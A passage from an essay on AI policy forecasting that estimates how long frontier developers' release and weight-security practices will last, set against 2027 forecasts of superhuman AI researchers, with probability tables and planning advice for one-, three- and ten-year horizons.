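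In 2026 the first reason looks weak, because OpenAI soon had a model that competed with Mythos Preview on one hacking test. The second reason looks somewhat better, since OpenAI also limited access at first, but it would fail if a less careful developer were close behind.

Nearcasting therefore still makes sense for events in the next year or two, but planners should also vary the release arrangements they assume. The most important questions are who holds the weights, whether rivals would wait, and whether a government could stop a release. Two possible answers to each give eight versions of the present, which is manageable because a planner can treat versions that lead to the same advice as one.

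The exercise also needs repeating more often than it might have in 2022, because a policy like Anthropic's can now change several times in a year. Karnofsky, distinguishing climate from weather, thought it reasonable to predict that the world will warm over several decades, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks away. It is similarly reasonable to predict that closed developers will guard their best weights, even though nobody can say which model DeepSeek will publish in March.

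### If AI researchers arrive in 2027

How long a framework needs to last depends on what it is for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

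Their main evidence is METR's investigation of Anthropic. They calculate that AI has already sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even in the most aggressive version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

The group's methods give different dates. Its main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of how good AI is at choosing research directions gives July or September 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, comes from a method based on how much faster employees say AI makes them.

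The next table shows the chance that Anthropic's current policy structure, introduced in February 2026, will still be in force on dates like these. It uses the earlier estimates of how long practices last and adds a much later date in case the forecast is wrong.

| If the AI researcher arrives on | Constant rate since 2019 | Constant rate since 2025 | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2027 | 94% | 87% | 77% |
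| 30 September 2027 | 82% | 62% | 49% |
| 30 June 2028 | 68% | 40% | 33% |
| 31 December 2030 | 36% | 9% | 16% |

A framework that probably won't last three years could therefore still be in force when it matters most. Improving the present rules is more useful than designing their replacements if the event comes in 2027, though much of that work may no longer apply by 2030.

These chances are probably too high, because they were calculated as if the two events were unrelated. A company close to automating its own research has more reason than usual to rewrite its rules, and Anthropic was already considering an update in November. The authors also want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause would delay the AI researcher and end today's release practices sooner.

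A company would also probably use such a system internally before offering it to anyone, so conditions for publishing weights or opening an API might never apply. The rules that matter would then be those on internal use, such as Anthropic's promise to keep central logs of critical AI development, and on protection against theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights too.

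A much older promise, in OpenAI's Charter, could also become relevant. OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building AI able to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If the new forecast is right, a leading developer may meet that condition soon. But OpenAI has never announced that a rival had met it, so we can't tell much about the promise's strength from how long it has lasted. The same was true of Anthropic's promise to pause.

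### How quickly the forecasts themselves change

Timeline forecasts have been less stable than most of the frameworks. The AI 2027 scenario of April 2025 placed fully autonomous programming in 2027. By January 2026 that forecast had moved to the early 2030s, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, a summary of a Guardian report. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. The sharp revision came less than three months after that.

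These forecasts don't all concern the same milestone, and replacing programmers is easier than replacing the best researchers. The forecasters deserve credit for publicly moving their dates both earlier and later. Still, a plan that depends on their most recent forecast could be out of date within months.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. This advice is sound even for someone who thinks both forecasts are too early, because it doesn't require choosing between them.

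### What to assume for one, three and ten years

Whether to rely on an arrangement also depends on what happens if it ends. Suppose, with invented figures, that preparing a fallback costs $1 million and not having one when the arrangement ends costs $5 million. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of the arrangement ending is above 20%. At the constant rate, a typical practice has a 22% chance of ending within one year and a 53% chance within three, so a fallback is only just worth including in a one-year plan. If not having one cost only $2 million, the threshold would be 50%, and only the three-year plan would need a fallback.

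In the table below, "yes" means a plan can rely on the feature, "with a fallback" means it can if it also prepares for the alternative, and "no" means the plan should work with or without the feature. These ratings are judgements, and the formulas help with only some of them.

| Feature of present deployment | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights already published stay in circulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
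| Large developers must disclose how they manage severe risks | Yes | With a fallback | No |
| Leading closed developers keep their best weights private | Yes | With a fallback | No |
| Someone keeps publishing strong new weights | Yes | With a fallback | No |
| The public can use the strongest closed models | With a fallback | No | No |
| Only vetted users have today's best hacking abilities | No | No | No |
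| A named company keeps its present release policy | No | No | No |
| US federal testing stays voluntary and exempts open models | No | No | No |

The prediction in the first row is the safest because it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. As Özcan and colleagues emphasise, nobody can contain weights after release. Argumenty i Fakty notes that Russian developers who adapt Chinese models can keep using the versions they have downloaded, whatever DeepSeek does next. Defenders should therefore assume that an attacker with enough hardware in 2036 will have at least the abilities of today's open models.

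Disclosure duties will probably last another year because legislatures rarely repeal a new law that quickly. Congress could replace the state laws within three years, and nobody knows what it would put in their place.

For private weights, the two estimates are close at one year but far apart at ten. OpenAI's hosted-only practice is six and a half years old, so Gott's rule gives it an 87% chance of lasting another year, 68% for three years and 39% for ten. The constant rate gives 78%, 47% and 8%. Theft may be a greater danger than a change of policy. The State of AI Report predicts, in a forecast not yet resolved, that an AI-led attack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model by its 2027 edition.

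The supply of new open weights doesn't depend on one company. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong open models, and Meta and Amazon now release open weights too. But Webster is sure the Chinese government could stop all seven Chinese developers. If every developer stopped releasing open weights while closed developers kept improving, the best open model would fall another day behind the closed ones each day. The lag was 93 days on 3 December 2026, so a halt on that date would bring it to at least 458 days a year later.

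Public access to the strongest closed models is less likely to last than the secrecy of their weights. Anthropic has already delayed some releases, and employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed keeping future models for internal use. A business that relies on a hosted model should be able to switch to an older one.

Restrictions on models' hacking abilities will probably stay in place after they stop being useful. If open models remain four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, people will be able to download something like today's restricted abilities by mid-2027. It may take longer, because the best closed models have recently made unusually large jumps and some Chinese developers now weaken their models' hacking abilities before release. Hospitals and power companies should still prepare for the earlier date.

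A company's policy can change a great deal in a year, as DeepSeek's did between its release of V3.2 and its December 2026 policy. Exame expects DeepSeek to approve hosted access and downloads separately, so a business that can use either is safer than one that needs the weights. American federal policy has been no steadier, and the exemption for open models was in doubt from the start.

History gives little support for ten-year predictions about any access that depends on a developer's choice. In 2017 Bostrom described the leading companies as highly open, noting that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Anyone who then expected the strongest systems to stay that open for a decade would have been wrong about OpenAI by 2020.
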